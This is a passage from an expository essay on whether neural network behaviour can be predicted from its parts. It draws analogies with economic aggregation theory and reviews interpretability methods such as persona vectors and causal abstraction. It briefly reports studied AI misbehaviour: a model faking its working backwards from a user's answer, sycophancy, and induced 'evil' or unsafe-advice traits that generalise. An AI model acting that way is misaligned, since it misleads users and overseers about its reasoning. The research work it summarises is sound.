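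The comparison with meteorology is a weaker argument for studying the whole directly than it seems. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because they have reliable equations for pressure, temperature and wind, but nobody has found similar equations for a language model's output. Researchers, unlike the driver, can also look inside the system they are trying to predict.

The policy writer Dean Ball reaches a similar view through the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Ball describes neural networks as emergent orders, which, like markets, arise from human action but not from human design. Training keeps whatever works, whether or not people can follow the mechanism. Ball adds an idea from Stephen Wolfram, who calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its result is to run every step. Even complete information about the parts of such a process provides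 no shortcut.

Some properties of a network may still be predictable, and neither Ball nor Wolfram proves that trained networks are irreducible in the relevant respects. If they were, the argument would also count against high-level laws, because a reliable law about the whole is itself a shortcut, and only testing would be left. Ball expects engineers to make networks "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable", but perhaps never perfectly so.

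### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone can compress a leading model into an explanation that a person can hold in mind. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation takes perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte, or a billionth of a terabyte. If that much compression were possible, they add, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that if simple rules could recognise pedestrians in pictures, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

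This is a good argument against a short account of everything a model does, but many useful questions are much narrower. Knowing that Claude 3.5 Haiku works backwards from the user's answer was enough to forecast how it would fake its working on the impossible calculation. Similarly, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* points out that engineers can prove that a large program, such as the core of an operating system, has a particular property without a one-paragraph summary of it. Software is an easier case, though, because programmers wrote the code to be understood. Narrow explanations are least helpful when someone asks whether a model will ever do a certain thing, because the answer may depend on any part of the network.

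Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher then at Apollo Research, gave a bolder reply in a September 2023 public debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a critic of the field. According to the transcript, Bushnaq argued that it must be possible to describe a network more briefly than by listing its weights, because networks work on data they weren't trained on. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights. A polynomial with as many coefficients, fitted to the same text, would effectively be a lookup table and would fail on new text.

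He supported this with a correction to a standard formula. Statisticians often penalise a model with *k* adjustable numbers, fitted to *n* data points, by about (*k*/2) × ln *n*. The formula assumes that every setting of those numbers gives a different model. Many settings of a network's weights do exactly the same thing, so Bushnaq would count fewer of them:

penalty ≈ ((*k* − *m*)/2) × ln *n*,

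where *m* is the number of independent directions in which the weights can change without making the fit any worse. Take the function *y* = *a* × *b* × *x*, and suppose that the data call for a slope of 6. Then *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 fit perfectly, but so do 1 and 6, or any other pair on the same curve. Here *k* is 2 and *m* is 1, so the two numbers count as one. Bushnaq thinks that training finds solutions with a very large *m*.

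Segerie called this probably one of the best arguments for interpretability he had heard, but noted that a short description need not be understandable to humans, and that parts of a chess program might just be memorised endgames. Bushnaq answered that researchers could set stored facts aside as a database and study the rest. He admitted that it was a "leap of faith" to suppose the short description would look like a step-by-step algorithm. The description may also not be very short, since one a thousand times smaller than a terabyte is still a gigabyte, or roughly a thousand long books.

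### Edge cases

A summary keeps the main patterns and drops the exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that this is especially bad for safety because much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers, and risks often arise in those cases. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that trying to explain something leads learners to look for general patterns and may make them overlook exceptions.

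This and the argument about size leave interpretability researchers to choose between a short explanation that will miss edge cases and a complete one that will be too long to read. Bushnaq insists on a description exactly equivalent to the network, which means giving up on one that fits in a paragraph. Researchers who study the whole face at least as much difficulty, because a high-level description of a model is also a compression, usually a more severe one, and can leave out the one input in a million that matters.

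### The record of failed results

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a decade of disappointments. In a 2021 study, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT, a language model from Google, and found a convincing pattern. When they used a different collection of text, the neuron responded to other kinds of sentences. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly matter to a model's decision, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did one task. They found components that seemed to be responsible, but these performed worse when the question's format changed slightly.

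Bushnaq would accept much of this. He said in the debate that most published interpretability was very bad, and blamed the choice of parts. Someone with a record of every transistor in a laptop can't work out which one belongs to the web browser, because the same transistors serve every program. The sensible approach is to translate the transistor states back into program code, where the browser and the operating system are separate. In Bushnaq's view, researchers who ask what a neuron means are making the same mistake. The BERT result supports him, but he was still only hoping for better units. The only reverse engineering he would call probably right was of a small network trained to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

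Opinions have since moved in both directions. Segerie later wrote that some of his criticisms were now incorrect and that he had become more hopeful, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. Hendrycks and Hiscott list the same technique among the failures because Google DeepMind gave it lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results. They don't discuss the attribution graphs that Anthropic published that month, which are better evidence for the field than anything on their list.

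### Danger as a property of the whole

Segerie's most important objection, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), is that features aren't dangerous in themselves, just as we can learn little about how dangerous something is from how dangerous its individual atoms are. Even with perfect features, this would be a problem for researchers who hope to list every feature in a model and check the list for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a model that would misuse a gun or to one that recognises guns in order to warn people. The abilities that worry safety researchers, such as hacking, depend on many harmless components. A model's awareness of its own situation, for example, probably draws on features for the date, the user's location and the user's needs, and removing those would make the model worse at its job.

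Some behaviour also depends on things outside the network. Segerie gives the example of a system that follows whatever is written in a recipe book. Inspecting the system's weights will not reveal what it is going to cook. This limits any forecast from components, though a forecaster who knew that the system follows the book would at least know to check the recipes.

Segerie also complained that interpretability explained things only after other people had discovered them. Induction heads, for example, explained a sudden improvement that researchers could already see in a model's outputs. This complaint was fair in 2023. It is less fair after the forecasts by Li and colleagues, but such successes are still few and mostly small.

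### Working with patterns across many neurons

The alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend is representation engineering, which starts from a property of interest and looks for a matching pattern in the activity of many neurons at once. In a simple version, a researcher runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ mainly in that property, for example by telling it to answer honestly or dishonestly. The average activity in the dishonest runs, subtracted from the average in the honest ones, gives a direction *v*. The researcher can measure how far new activity *h* points along *v*, or replace *h* with

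*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

where a positive *α* strengthens the property and a negative one weakens it. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that such methods have made models more honest, more resistant to attack and less able to recall dangerous knowledge. They don't require anyone to know which circuits produce the pattern.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support working at this level by noting that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, so the organisation of the components seems to matter more than any one of them. Like the backup heads described earlier, this result is a reason to be wary of ablations, but it doesn't show that high-level patterns predict behaviour any better.

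This approach is also closer to mechanistic interpretability than the article's title suggests. A direction that tracks honesty is a feature in the sense used here, and the main difference is that the researcher chose the property first. Amodei hoped for an MRI scan of AI models. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that a real MRI shows which brain regions are active without tracing thoughts neuron by neuron, which is close to what they propose.

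Segerie saw promise in changing a model's goals this way, because researchers wouldn't have to reverse-engineer everything else. But he doubted that adding a direction achieves much more than a well-chosen prompt, and he didn't see how to use it reliably against deception. Researchers can also push a model towards honesty without knowing when it will lie. A direction found with one set of prompts may track something else in another, as the BERT neuron did, so researchers have to test directions on new data too.

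## The case for a description between the parts and the whole

A direction that tracks honesty summarizes the activity of thousands of neurons in one number. Researchers who rely on it assume that this number keeps the information they need to predict the network's behavior. Some economists and interpretability researchers think most useful prediction works this way. In their view, a forecaster needs a description that keeps only the details relevant to the prediction, rather than a record of every part or a theory that ignores the parts.

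A summary keeps enough detail if two states with the same summary always lead to the same outcome. Total income fails this test for the two households described earlier, because the same total can produce different amounts of spending.

### When total income is enough

In 1953 the economist Terence Gorman worked out when total income passes. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, write the requirement as

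*D*(*p*, *y*₁ + … + *yₙ*) = *D*₁(*p*, *y*₁) + … + *Dₙ*(*p*, *yₙ*),

where *p* is the list of prices, *yᵢ* is the income of household *i*, and *Dᵢ* is what that household buys. If this is to hold however the income is divided, every household must spend an extra pound in the same way. The households may still differ in what they buy to begin with.

Suppose that one household spends £40 a week on food plus 20p of each pound of income, and another spends £100 plus 20p of each pound. Their joint income is £1,000. If the first household gets £300 of it, the two households spend £100 and £240 on food. If it gets £700, they spend £180 and £160. The total is £340 either way, so an economist can predict it from joint income without knowing who earns what. But if the second household spends 30p of each pound instead of 20p, the totals become £410 and £370, and the economist needs to know how the income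 is divided.

Real households don't all spend an extra pound the same way, so exact aggregation is rare. Jackson and Yariv point out that most economic models don't need what Gorman required, a summary that works for every possible division of income. They therefore ask whether a group can at least have a representative of the same type as its members. For example, two people might share a reward and have fixed levels of risk aversion, 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other on a standard scale. If they count equally, the group's aversion is 0.5 when the reward is 1 unit and about 0.24 when it is 100 units, because the less risk-averse person has more influence as the reward grows. The group is therefore not the same type as its members, whose aversion stays fixed. Jackson and Yariv prove that when people consume separately, a representative of the same type exists only if everybody values an extra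 unit of consumption equally, however much they already have, which economic models almost never assume.

### Regularity that comes from differences

The German economist Werner Hildenbrand showed that variety among households can also help a forecaster. Economists would like to prove that people buy less of a good when its price rises, but for a single household they can't. A higher price of bread makes other foods look cheaper, which reduces bread purchases. It also makes the household poorer, and a poor family may respond by giving up meat and buying more bread. For a small rise in price,

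change in purchases per unit of price = *s* − *q* × *m*,

where *s* is the first effect and is never positive, *q* is the amount the household buys, and *m* is how much more it would buy with an extra pound of income. If *m* is sufficiently negative, the household buys more bread at the higher price.

In 1983 Hildenbrand considered a population with identical tastes whose incomes are spread evenly from zero to some maximum *Y*. If *q* is the quantity a household buys and *m* is the rate at which *q* rises with income, then *q* × *m* is half the rate at which *q*² rises with income. Its sum over all incomes therefore depends only on *q*² at the two ends. A household with no income buys nothing, so the average of *q* × *m* is *q*(*Y*)²/(2*Y*), which cannot be negative. For example, bread purchases might climb to ten loaves a week at a modest income and fall to four at the top income of £1,000.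 Although *m* is negative where purchases fall, the average is still 16/2,000, or 0.008, and total demand falls when the price rises.

Incomes are not spread evenly, and Hildenbrand later replaced this assumption with a weaker one, that purchases vary more among richer households. British and French household surveys supported the weaker assumption. The derivation still takes incomes as given, whereas in a full model of an economy they change with prices. The forecaster needs a fact about the population that no study of a single household could supply. The result doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, because neurons have no single quantity that, like income, varies smoothly across all of them.

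### Forecasting an economy from its average wealth

Gorman's condition can also hold nearly enough. In 1998 Per Krusell and Anthony Smith simulated an economy whose households differ in wealth and cannot fully insure themselves against losing their jobs. To decide how much to save, each household must forecast wages and interest rates. These depend on the economy's total capital, and next quarter's capital depends in principle on what every single household owns. Krusell and Smith let the households use only the average, *K*. In good times the rule was

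log *K*(next quarter) = 0.095 + 0.962 × log *K*,

with slightly different numbers for recessions. From an average of 12, it forecasts about 12.01. The rule explained 99.9998% of the variation in the logarithm of next quarter's capital.

It works because nearly all households in the model save about the same share of an extra dollar. The poorest don't, but they own so little that their behaviour hardly affects the total. The score makes the rule look a little more accurate than it is. Wouter den Haan later noted that the test restarts from the true value each quarter, so a rule can score very well even if its errors build up over a long forecast.

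Average wealth is no longer enough when the model or the question changes. Kaplan, Moll and Violante (2018) built a model in which many households have little cash and keep most of their wealth in assets that are costly to sell, such as houses. They spend much of any extra income immediately. When the central bank in the model cuts interest rates, most of the effect on spending comes through higher wages and employment, and the size of the effect depends on who receives the extra income. So two economies with the same average wealth can respond differently to the same cut.

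### Small models that stand in for a network

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) compare studying a neural network to studying "the weather or an economy", since all three have many small, densely connected variables. They suggest grouping these into a few large variables to form a small causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on the others. This model counts as an abstraction of the network only if changing a value inside the network has the same effect as changing the matching value in the model.

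Geiger and colleagues' worked example is a puzzle about four shapes. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two do too, or if neither pair matches. The small model has a variable *A* for whether the first pair matches and *B* for whether the second pair does, and it outputs "true" when *A* and *B* agree. They then set the weights of a network by hand so that four neurons in its first hidden layer correspond to *A* and the other four to *B*.

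When this network is given three triangles followed by a square, *A* is true and *B* is false, so the answer is "false". We can then run it on a square followed by three triangles, where *A* is false, and copy the activations of the four *A* neurons into the first run. *A* and *B* are now both false in the small model, so the answer should switch to "true", and in the network it does. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with the result predicted in advance. They checked every possible swap, including more than half a million that take *A* from one input and *B* from another, and the small model and the network always agreed. When the match is imperfect, the share of swaps on which they agree measures how close it is.

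To reduce the network to the small model, a researcher ignores some neurons, merges others into single variables, and then merges ranges of activation into values such as true and false. The last step is easy to get wrong. If a bird pecks at anything red, explaining a peck by saying the target was crimson is misleading, because it suggests the bird would have ignored scarlet.

A trained network is harder to analyze because nobody has arranged its neurons conveniently. In a network trained on the same puzzle, the weights did not show whether it used this method, but Geiger and colleagues could recover the variables by rotating its activations into new coordinates. A small model that passes such tests predicts what the network will do after untested internal changes. Huang and colleagues have also used the approach to forecast whether a model will answer unfamiliar inputs correctly. But the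 researcher first has to think of a candidate algorithm, which is easy for a puzzle about shapes and much harder for a tendency to flatter people.

### One direction for a character trait

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. Researchers can find one from only a description of a trait in words, such as sycophancy, which means agreeing with users whether or not they are right. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain that the method is much the same as for the honesty direction described earlier: researchers compare average activity under two opposite prompts. Before averaging, the researchers have a second model grade the answers and discard those that are incoherent or fail to show what the prompt asked for.

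Chen and colleagues used these vectors to study how further training changes a model's character. They fine-tuned two open-weight models on a range of datasets and measured how far the models' activity moved along the vectors for evil, sycophancy and making things up. Movement along a trait's vector correlated with how strongly the model then showed that trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. Movement along the other traits' vectors also correlated with how strongly the model showed the trait, with coefficients between 0.34 and 0.86, so part of the signal was a general change for the worse.

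A developer can take that measurement only after training the model. Forecasting the change from the training data, by checking how far the data pushes activity along the vector, would be more useful. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that data that pushed activity further along the evil direction led to stronger evil behaviour after training. Answers written in the voice of an evil character pushed it further than answers that were merely wrong.

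A summary is most useful for forecasting if it still holds after the change whose effects one wants to predict. Lucas hoped that preferences and technology would stay the same when policy changed, and there is some evidence that persona vectors keep working after further training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted these vectors from successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, and could still steer the finished model. The vectors did change during training, however, and the earliest had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

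Coarse laws can also leave out the network's activity altogether. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice in one area, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice in another, such as do-it-yourself. They converted each rate *p* to a position *z*(*p*) on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The results then fell close to a straight line,

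*z*(*p* in the new area) ≈ *α* + *β* × *z*(*p* in the training area).

Across models and training settings, the line explained at least 90% of the variation for each of the 14 pairs of areas in the main results, which also covered sycophancy. For models left out of the fit, the median share explained fell to 67% for unsafe advice but stayed at 94% for sycophancy. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for persona vectors, which start from different information. Still, a correlation of 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds, because a straight line fitted to behaviour alone can do about as well.

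The line for unsafe advice has the kind of weakness Lucas described. Its slope stayed much the same when Mukherjee and colleagues changed the learning rate or the length of training, but it depended on which layers they trained. From medicine to do-it-yourself, the slope was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. A developer who had fitted the line to ordinary training would therefore misjudge a model trained only in its last layers. Knowing which layers changed, a small piece of internal information, improves the forecast here. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

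*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average to how strongly the trait correlates with success. The experiment rewarded a model only for correct answers to arithmetic questions, some of which came with a wrong hint from the user. Estimates from the equation stayed within 0.016 of the measured change in how often the model followed wrong hints. These estimates add up measurements taken during training, so they are closer to a record of the change than to a forecast.

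### What circuits leave out

Two proposals from 2026 argue, for different reasons, that finding circuits is not enough. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe that interpretability researchers have mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks and have done less to explain how and why training produces them. They want a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training that predicts averages and totals the way physics predicts the pressure of a gas.

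One of their examples concerns sharpness, a measure of how steeply the error curves as the weights change. Near a minimum, the error along the most sharply curved direction is approximately ½*Sw*², where *S* is the sharpness and *w* is the distance from the minimum. A training step with learning rate *η* turns *w* into (1 − *ηS*)*w*. The distance shrinks if *S* is below 2/*η*, but above that limit each step overshoots by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. In experiments on several kinds of network that used the whole dataset at every step, sharpness climbed to about 2/*η* and hovered there without training breaking down.

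That is a law about a whole network, and people can use it without understanding any individual neuron. But it has nothing to do with whether the model is honest. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and they expect interpretability to connect it to a model's abilities and personality. For now, learning mechanics is much better at predicting how training will go than what the trained model will do.

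In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) focus more on how the parts fit together. They argue that if researchers divide a network in the wrong places, "even perfectly described parts will not add up" to an explanation of the whole. Their example is a model that identifies an animal and its colour. The two calculations are tangled together in the model's original layout, but a different layout separates them while producing the same outputs.

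To choose between layouts, they look for the shortest description from which one could rebuild every component to within a set tolerance. Calling a component "a mathematical function" is true but fails, because nobody could rebuild anything from it. The length includes the wiring as well as the components:

length = *L*(wiring) + *L*(component 1) + … + *L*(component *n*).

Dividing a component into simpler pieces shortens the later terms but lengthens the first, so at some point further division stops helping. A separate measure covers how hard the pieces are for a person to understand. Gauderis and colleagues argue that anyone who can rebuild every component can combine them to recover the behaviour of the whole. The recovery is exact only if the tolerance is zero. The transcoders behind attribution graphs imitated each layer fairly well, but their errors still grew from layer to layer.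 The proposal is only a theory so far, and Gauderis and colleagues leave practical tools to future work.

### Finding the right variables

A description between the parts and the whole needs suitable variables, and a good fit is weaker evidence of having found them than it seems. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied ways of translating a network's activity into the variables of a small causal model. They proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm that performs the same task.

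They also tried it on the name-completion task from the 2022 circuit described earlier. With a sufficiently flexible translation, untrained language models with random weights scored 100% on interchange interventions, because the translation supplied all the skill. The score came from examples the researchers had not used to fit the translation, so testing on fresh data did not expose the problem.

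Simple translations, such as rotations, allow far less of this. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, these translations came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. But a researcher who allows only simple translations assumes that networks store information in straight directions, and there is good evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

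Familiar words for character may not identify the right variables either. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained models to show one of 24 traits and measured how the others changed. Forecasts based on how traits go together in people had a rank correlation of only about 0.32 with the results. Training a model to be more cooperative made it more willing to help with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology suggests. The best forecast, with a correlation of 0.71, came from giving other models the same training and observing the results.

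Some questions may also have no good coarse variables. Simon and colleagues warn that most large-scale statistics of a network follow no simple law, or at least don't appear to until someone plots them against the right quantity. The economists Krusell and Smith had no guarantee that average wealth would be enough either. They learned that it was by simulating thousands of households and comparing the rule with the result, so they needed the full model to show that most of its detail was unnecessary.

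## What the nature of the parts says about the whole

Krusell and Smith had to simulate an entire economy because it was not enough to know that its households plan sensibly. The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, from the 1970s, shows how little follows from that kind of knowledge. An economist who knows only that everyone in a market has consistent preferences can conclude only three things about total demand. In much the same way, the universal approximation theorem shows how little someone can conclude about a network from knowing only what kind of neuron it contains.

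### The three properties that survive

The theorem concerns an economy without firms, in which people bring goods to a market and trade them at the going prices. A consumer's excess demand for a good is the amount they want at those prices minus the amount they brought. Kirman sets out the version that Gérard Debreu proved in 1974. Every consumer starts with some of every good, always prefers more to less, and prefers a mixture of two equally good bundles to either bundle alone. If consumer *i* brings the bundle *eᵢ* and wants the bundle *dᵢ*(*p*) at prices *p*, total excess demand is

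*Z*(*p*) = (*d*₁(*p*) − *e*₁) + … + (*dₙ*(*p*) − *eₙ*).

Three properties carry over from each consumer to the total:

1. *Z* is continuous. A tiny change in prices produces only a tiny change in what people want.
2. *Z* is homogeneous of degree zero, which means that *Z*(*λp*) = *Z*(*p*) for any positive number *λ*. If all prices double, the goods people brought are worth twice as much too, so nobody has a reason to buy anything different.
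3. *Z* obeys Walras's law, *p* · *Z*(*p*) = 0. Everyone spends exactly what their own goods are worth. So if people want £10 worth of bread more than there is, they must be offering £10 worth of other goods that nobody wants.

Debreu proved that nothing else carries over. For any function *f* with these three properties and any minimum price *ε*, however small, some group of consumers of the kind just described has a total excess demand equal to *f*(*p*) whenever all prices are above *ε*. According to *Multiple Equilibria in Exchange Economies*, the group needs no more members than there are goods. With two goods, if we drew a continuous curve that crosses zero seven times, some pair of orderly consumers would have that curve as their excess demand for the first good.

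Each crossing is an equilibrium, a price at which people want exactly what is available. A single consumer of this kind has only one equilibrium, because one person's choices are consistent. Someone who chooses bundle A when they could afford B will not choose B on another day when they could afford A, but a group of such people, taken as a whole, may.

Economists had already worked out which demand functions a single consistent consumer could have, and they considered this a success. *What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes* (2012) argues that the theorem came out of the same research, when economists asked the same question about total demand, but that they saw the answer as bad news.

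Because of the minimum price *ε*, the theorem doesn't cover prices near zero. Balasko objected that people want a great deal of a good when it is almost free, and that this rules out many of the functions the theorem seems to allow. Kirman doubts that the objection changes much. With two goods, this behaviour guarantees that the excess demand curve starts above zero and ends below, so there is at least one equilibrium, but it doesn't limit how many times the curve crosses zero in between. Wong (1997), in *Excess demand functions, equilibrium prices, and existence of equilibrium*, later extended the characterisation to sets of prices that include zero.

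The result does not require an unusual population of very different consumers. In 1976 Mantel showed that it holds even if every consumer's purchases grow in exact proportion to income. In 1986 Kirman and Koch showed that it holds even if all consumers have identical preferences and incomes that are arbitrarily close, but not exactly equal. Neither proportional purchases nor identical preferences are enough to rule out the result, but the two together are, because total income is then enough to predict total demand.

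### Two consumers and three equilibria

A standard textbook example shows how this happens with only two consumers and two goods. The first consumer ranks bundles by *x*₁ − *x*₂⁻⁸/8 and the second by *x*₂ − *x*₁⁻⁸/8, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the amounts of the two goods. The first starts with 2 units of good 1 and *r* units of good 2, where *r* is 2^(8/9) − 2^(1/9), or about 0.77. The second starts with *r* units of good 1 and 2 units of good 2.

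The first consumer always likes more of good 1 but badly needs about one unit of good 2, since the term *x*₂⁻⁸/8 becomes enormous when *x*₂ is much below 1 and hardly matters above it. Let good 2 cost 1 and good 1 cost *p*. The first consumer then buys *p*^(1/9) units of good 2, which stays between 0.93 and 1.08 as *p* goes from one half to 2, and keeps the rest of the budget in good 1. The second consumer wants *p*^(−1/9) units of good 1. Excess demand for good 1 is therefore

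*z*(*p*) = [2 + *r*/*p* − *p*^(−8/9)] + *p*^(−1/9) − (2 + *r*).

| Price of good 1 | First consumer wants | Second consumer wants | Total | Excess over the 2.7717 available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6578 | 1.1665 | 2.8243 | +0.0526 |
| 0.5 | 1.6916 | 1.0801 | 2.7717 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.7294 | 1.0404 | 2.7698 | −0.0019 |
| 1 | 1.7717 | 1.0000 | 2.7717 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.8171 | 0.9559 | 2.7730 | +0.0013 |
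| 2 | 1.8458 | 0.9259 | 2.7717 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.9013 | 0.8572 | 2.7585 | −0.0132 |

The market clears at prices of one half, 1 and 2. The first consumer causes the odd shape by wanting more of good 1 as its price rises. This is rational, because the consumer sells good 1 to pay for good 2 and needs to sell less of good 1 when its price is higher.

If the price rises when people want more than there is and falls when they want less, a price that starts at 0.7 will fall to 0.5, while one that starts at 1.5 will rise to 2. An economist who knew both consumers perfectly would still need to know the starting price to predict the final one. *An Example of a Trading Economy With Three Competitive Equilibria* (Shapley and Shubik, 1977) gives another numerical example.

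The number of equilibria also depends on exactly how much each consumer owns, which no description of the type of consumer includes. There are three equilibria when *r* is below 7/9, or about 0.778, and only one otherwise. If we raise *r* by less than 1%, the outer two disappear, although both consumers keep the same preferences.

### What the type of neuron implies

Something similar happens in the smallest neural networks. Researchers call the common neuron that turns negative sums into zero a ReLU, and write its function as relu(*x*). As its input rises, its output never falls. Three of them can be combined as

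*f*(*x*) = relu(*x*) − 2 relu(*x* − 1) + relu(*x* − 2).

This function is 0 until *x* = 0, climbs to 1 at *x* = 1, falls back to 0 at *x* = 2 and stays there. It can fall even though each neuron's output only rises, because the second neuron's output has a negative weight in the sum.

With enough of these "tents" side by side, each with its own height, a network can approximate any continuous curve by joining points on it with straight lines. For the curve *x*² between 0 and 1, tents spaced 0.1 apart give an error of at most 0.0025, and halving the spacing cuts the largest error to a quarter. In 1989, George Cybenko and others proved early versions of the universal approximation theorem, which extends this to many inputs. For any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and any tolerance, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that tolerance of the function. This holds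 for almost any type of neuron, and researchers have proved similar results for transformers.

Someone who knows only that a network consists of ReLUs can predict its behaviour about as well as someone who knows only that an economy consists of rational consumers can predict the economy's. In both cases, the nature of the parts still determines a few properties of the whole. A finite network of ReLUs is continuous and consists of straight pieces, so if we keep moving its input in one direction, the output eventually follows a straight line and can't rise and fall for ever as a sine wave does. We can predict this from the parts alone, but it is of little use for judging whether a model gives safe answers.

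The theorems differ in how many parts they require. Two consumers are enough to produce any excess demand curve for two goods, whereas a network needs more neurons to imitate a more complicated function. A network with one input and one hidden layer of *n* ReLUs can only compute functions with at most *n* kinks. Knowing a network's size as well as its type of neuron therefore rules out some behaviour, but not much when the network has billions of weights.

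### Calculating from the actual parts

Some economists draw a much stronger conclusion from the theorem. Rizvi (1994), in *The Microfoundations Project in General Equilibrium Theory*, argues that it ended the project of basing macroeconomics on such models, and that regularities in the whole economy are "intrinsically macroeconomic". Vienneau (2013), in *S. Abu Turab Rizvi, Not Steve Keen*, goes further, taking the theorem to show that explaining economies through individuals has failed altogether.

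That does not follow, because the theorem limits what an economist can infer from the *type* of consumer. An economist who knows the actual consumers can add up their excess demands to get the total, as in the table above. The year he published the theorem, Debreu gave a lecture, *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium* (Debreu, 1975), that described how to do this on a larger scale. The method divides the possible prices into a fine grid and follows a path through it to an approximate equilibrium. With ten goods and a grid of 100 steps along each edge, it rarely needed more than 2,000 iterations, and a computer of the time usually finished in under 15 seconds. The path leads to one equilibrium, so it does not show whether there are others.

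Debreu also asked whether small errors in the data would ruin the forecast. In almost all economies they would not, because the equilibria are separate points that shift only slightly when people's holdings shift slightly. The exceptions are borderline cases such as *r* = 7/9 in the example, where three equilibria merge into one. An economist is very unlikely to encounter an exact borderline case, but *r* = 0.772 is close enough to 7/9 (about 0.778) for an ordinary measurement error to change the forecast.

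The economists Crockett, Friedman and Oprea tried this kind of forecast on real people in *Naturally Occurring Preferences and General Equilibrium*. Each of 112 participants received either 100 tokens that paid out if a coin landed heads or 76 that paid out on tails, and could exchange some of one kind for the other. The economists gave each person 25 different prices, each one twice, and recorded what they chose. The researchers could then form an imaginary market from any group of participants and find its equilibrium by adding up the recorded choices, without assuming anything about why people chose as they did.

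The researchers first tried markets made of copies of just one heads-owner and one tails-owner. About half of these had several equilibria, none, or some other fault that prevented a clear forecast. But all 16 mixed markets they built from 12 different people had exactly one equilibrium. When those people then traded for real, prices and purchases usually settled close to the forecast. All the failures occurred in markets the researchers had marked in advance as fragile because the forecast was sensitive to inconsistency in people's repeated choices.

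This is the best evidence that the strange economies in the theorem are possible rather than typical, though it covers only two goods and a dozen people in a laboratory. Crockett and colleagues attribute the good behaviour to variety among people, whose odd responses tend to cancel out, as Hildenbrand's work would suggest. Nobody has shown that neurons cancel out in this way. But universal approximation likewise means only that, for any given behaviour, some setting of the weights produces it, and training does not choose a setting at random.

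Full access to the weights weakens the analogy further. Crockett and colleagues had to measure people's preferences, and people did not always repeat their choices, whereas the weights in a network's files are exact. The theorems therefore do not prevent us from calculating what a particular network will do, although the calculation may still take too much computation when the question covers a huge range of inputs.

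### What individual data add

Economists have also found that the theorem matters much less once they have some information about individuals. Brown and Matzkin (1996) showed in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold* that data on prices, each person's income and the total supply of goods can contradict the standard model, even without data on what each person bought.

Suppose that Ann and one other person buy apples and loaves. In the first year there are ten apples and one loaf, apples cost £3, loaves cost £1, and Ann has £6. She cannot have bought more than one loaf, so she spent at least £5 on apples. In the second year there are one apple and ten loaves, the two prices have swapped, and Ann again has £6, so she spent at least £5 on loaves. What she bought in the second year would have cost at most £4.67 at the first year's prices, and the same holds for her first-year purchases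 at the second year's prices. Each year, then, Ann spent £6 on one bundle when she could have bought the other for less. Nobody with fixed preferences who always wants more would do that both times, so no economy of textbook consumers could have produced these figures.

The contradiction depends on knowing Ann's income. If she might have had only £1 in the second year, it isn't strange that she bought something different. Rizvi makes essentially this reply in a 2006 review of the theorem's first thirty years. Brown and Matzkin's restrictions apply to data about individuals, while the models are supposed to explain how totals change.

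*Testable implications of general equilibrium theory* (Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues, 2002) supports both sides. If economists can observe how prices respond to what each person owns, the theory makes strong predictions, and in most cases they can even work out each person's preferences from prices. If they see only the total supply of each good, and there are at least as many people as goods, the theory no longer makes those predictions. Preferences also can't be recovered when purchases are proportional to income. This is one of the conditions that make it easier to aggregate people's behavior, and the easier that is, the less the total reveals about each person.

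Rizvi's reply carries little weight for someone who has a network's files, since they have no reason to work from totals alone. It carries more for a regulator or customer who can only send prompts to a company's model and read the answers, because they are in much the same position as an economist who has only aggregate data.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Interpretability researchers want a short explanation of how a network reached its output. Even when they know every weight, there may be many such explanations.

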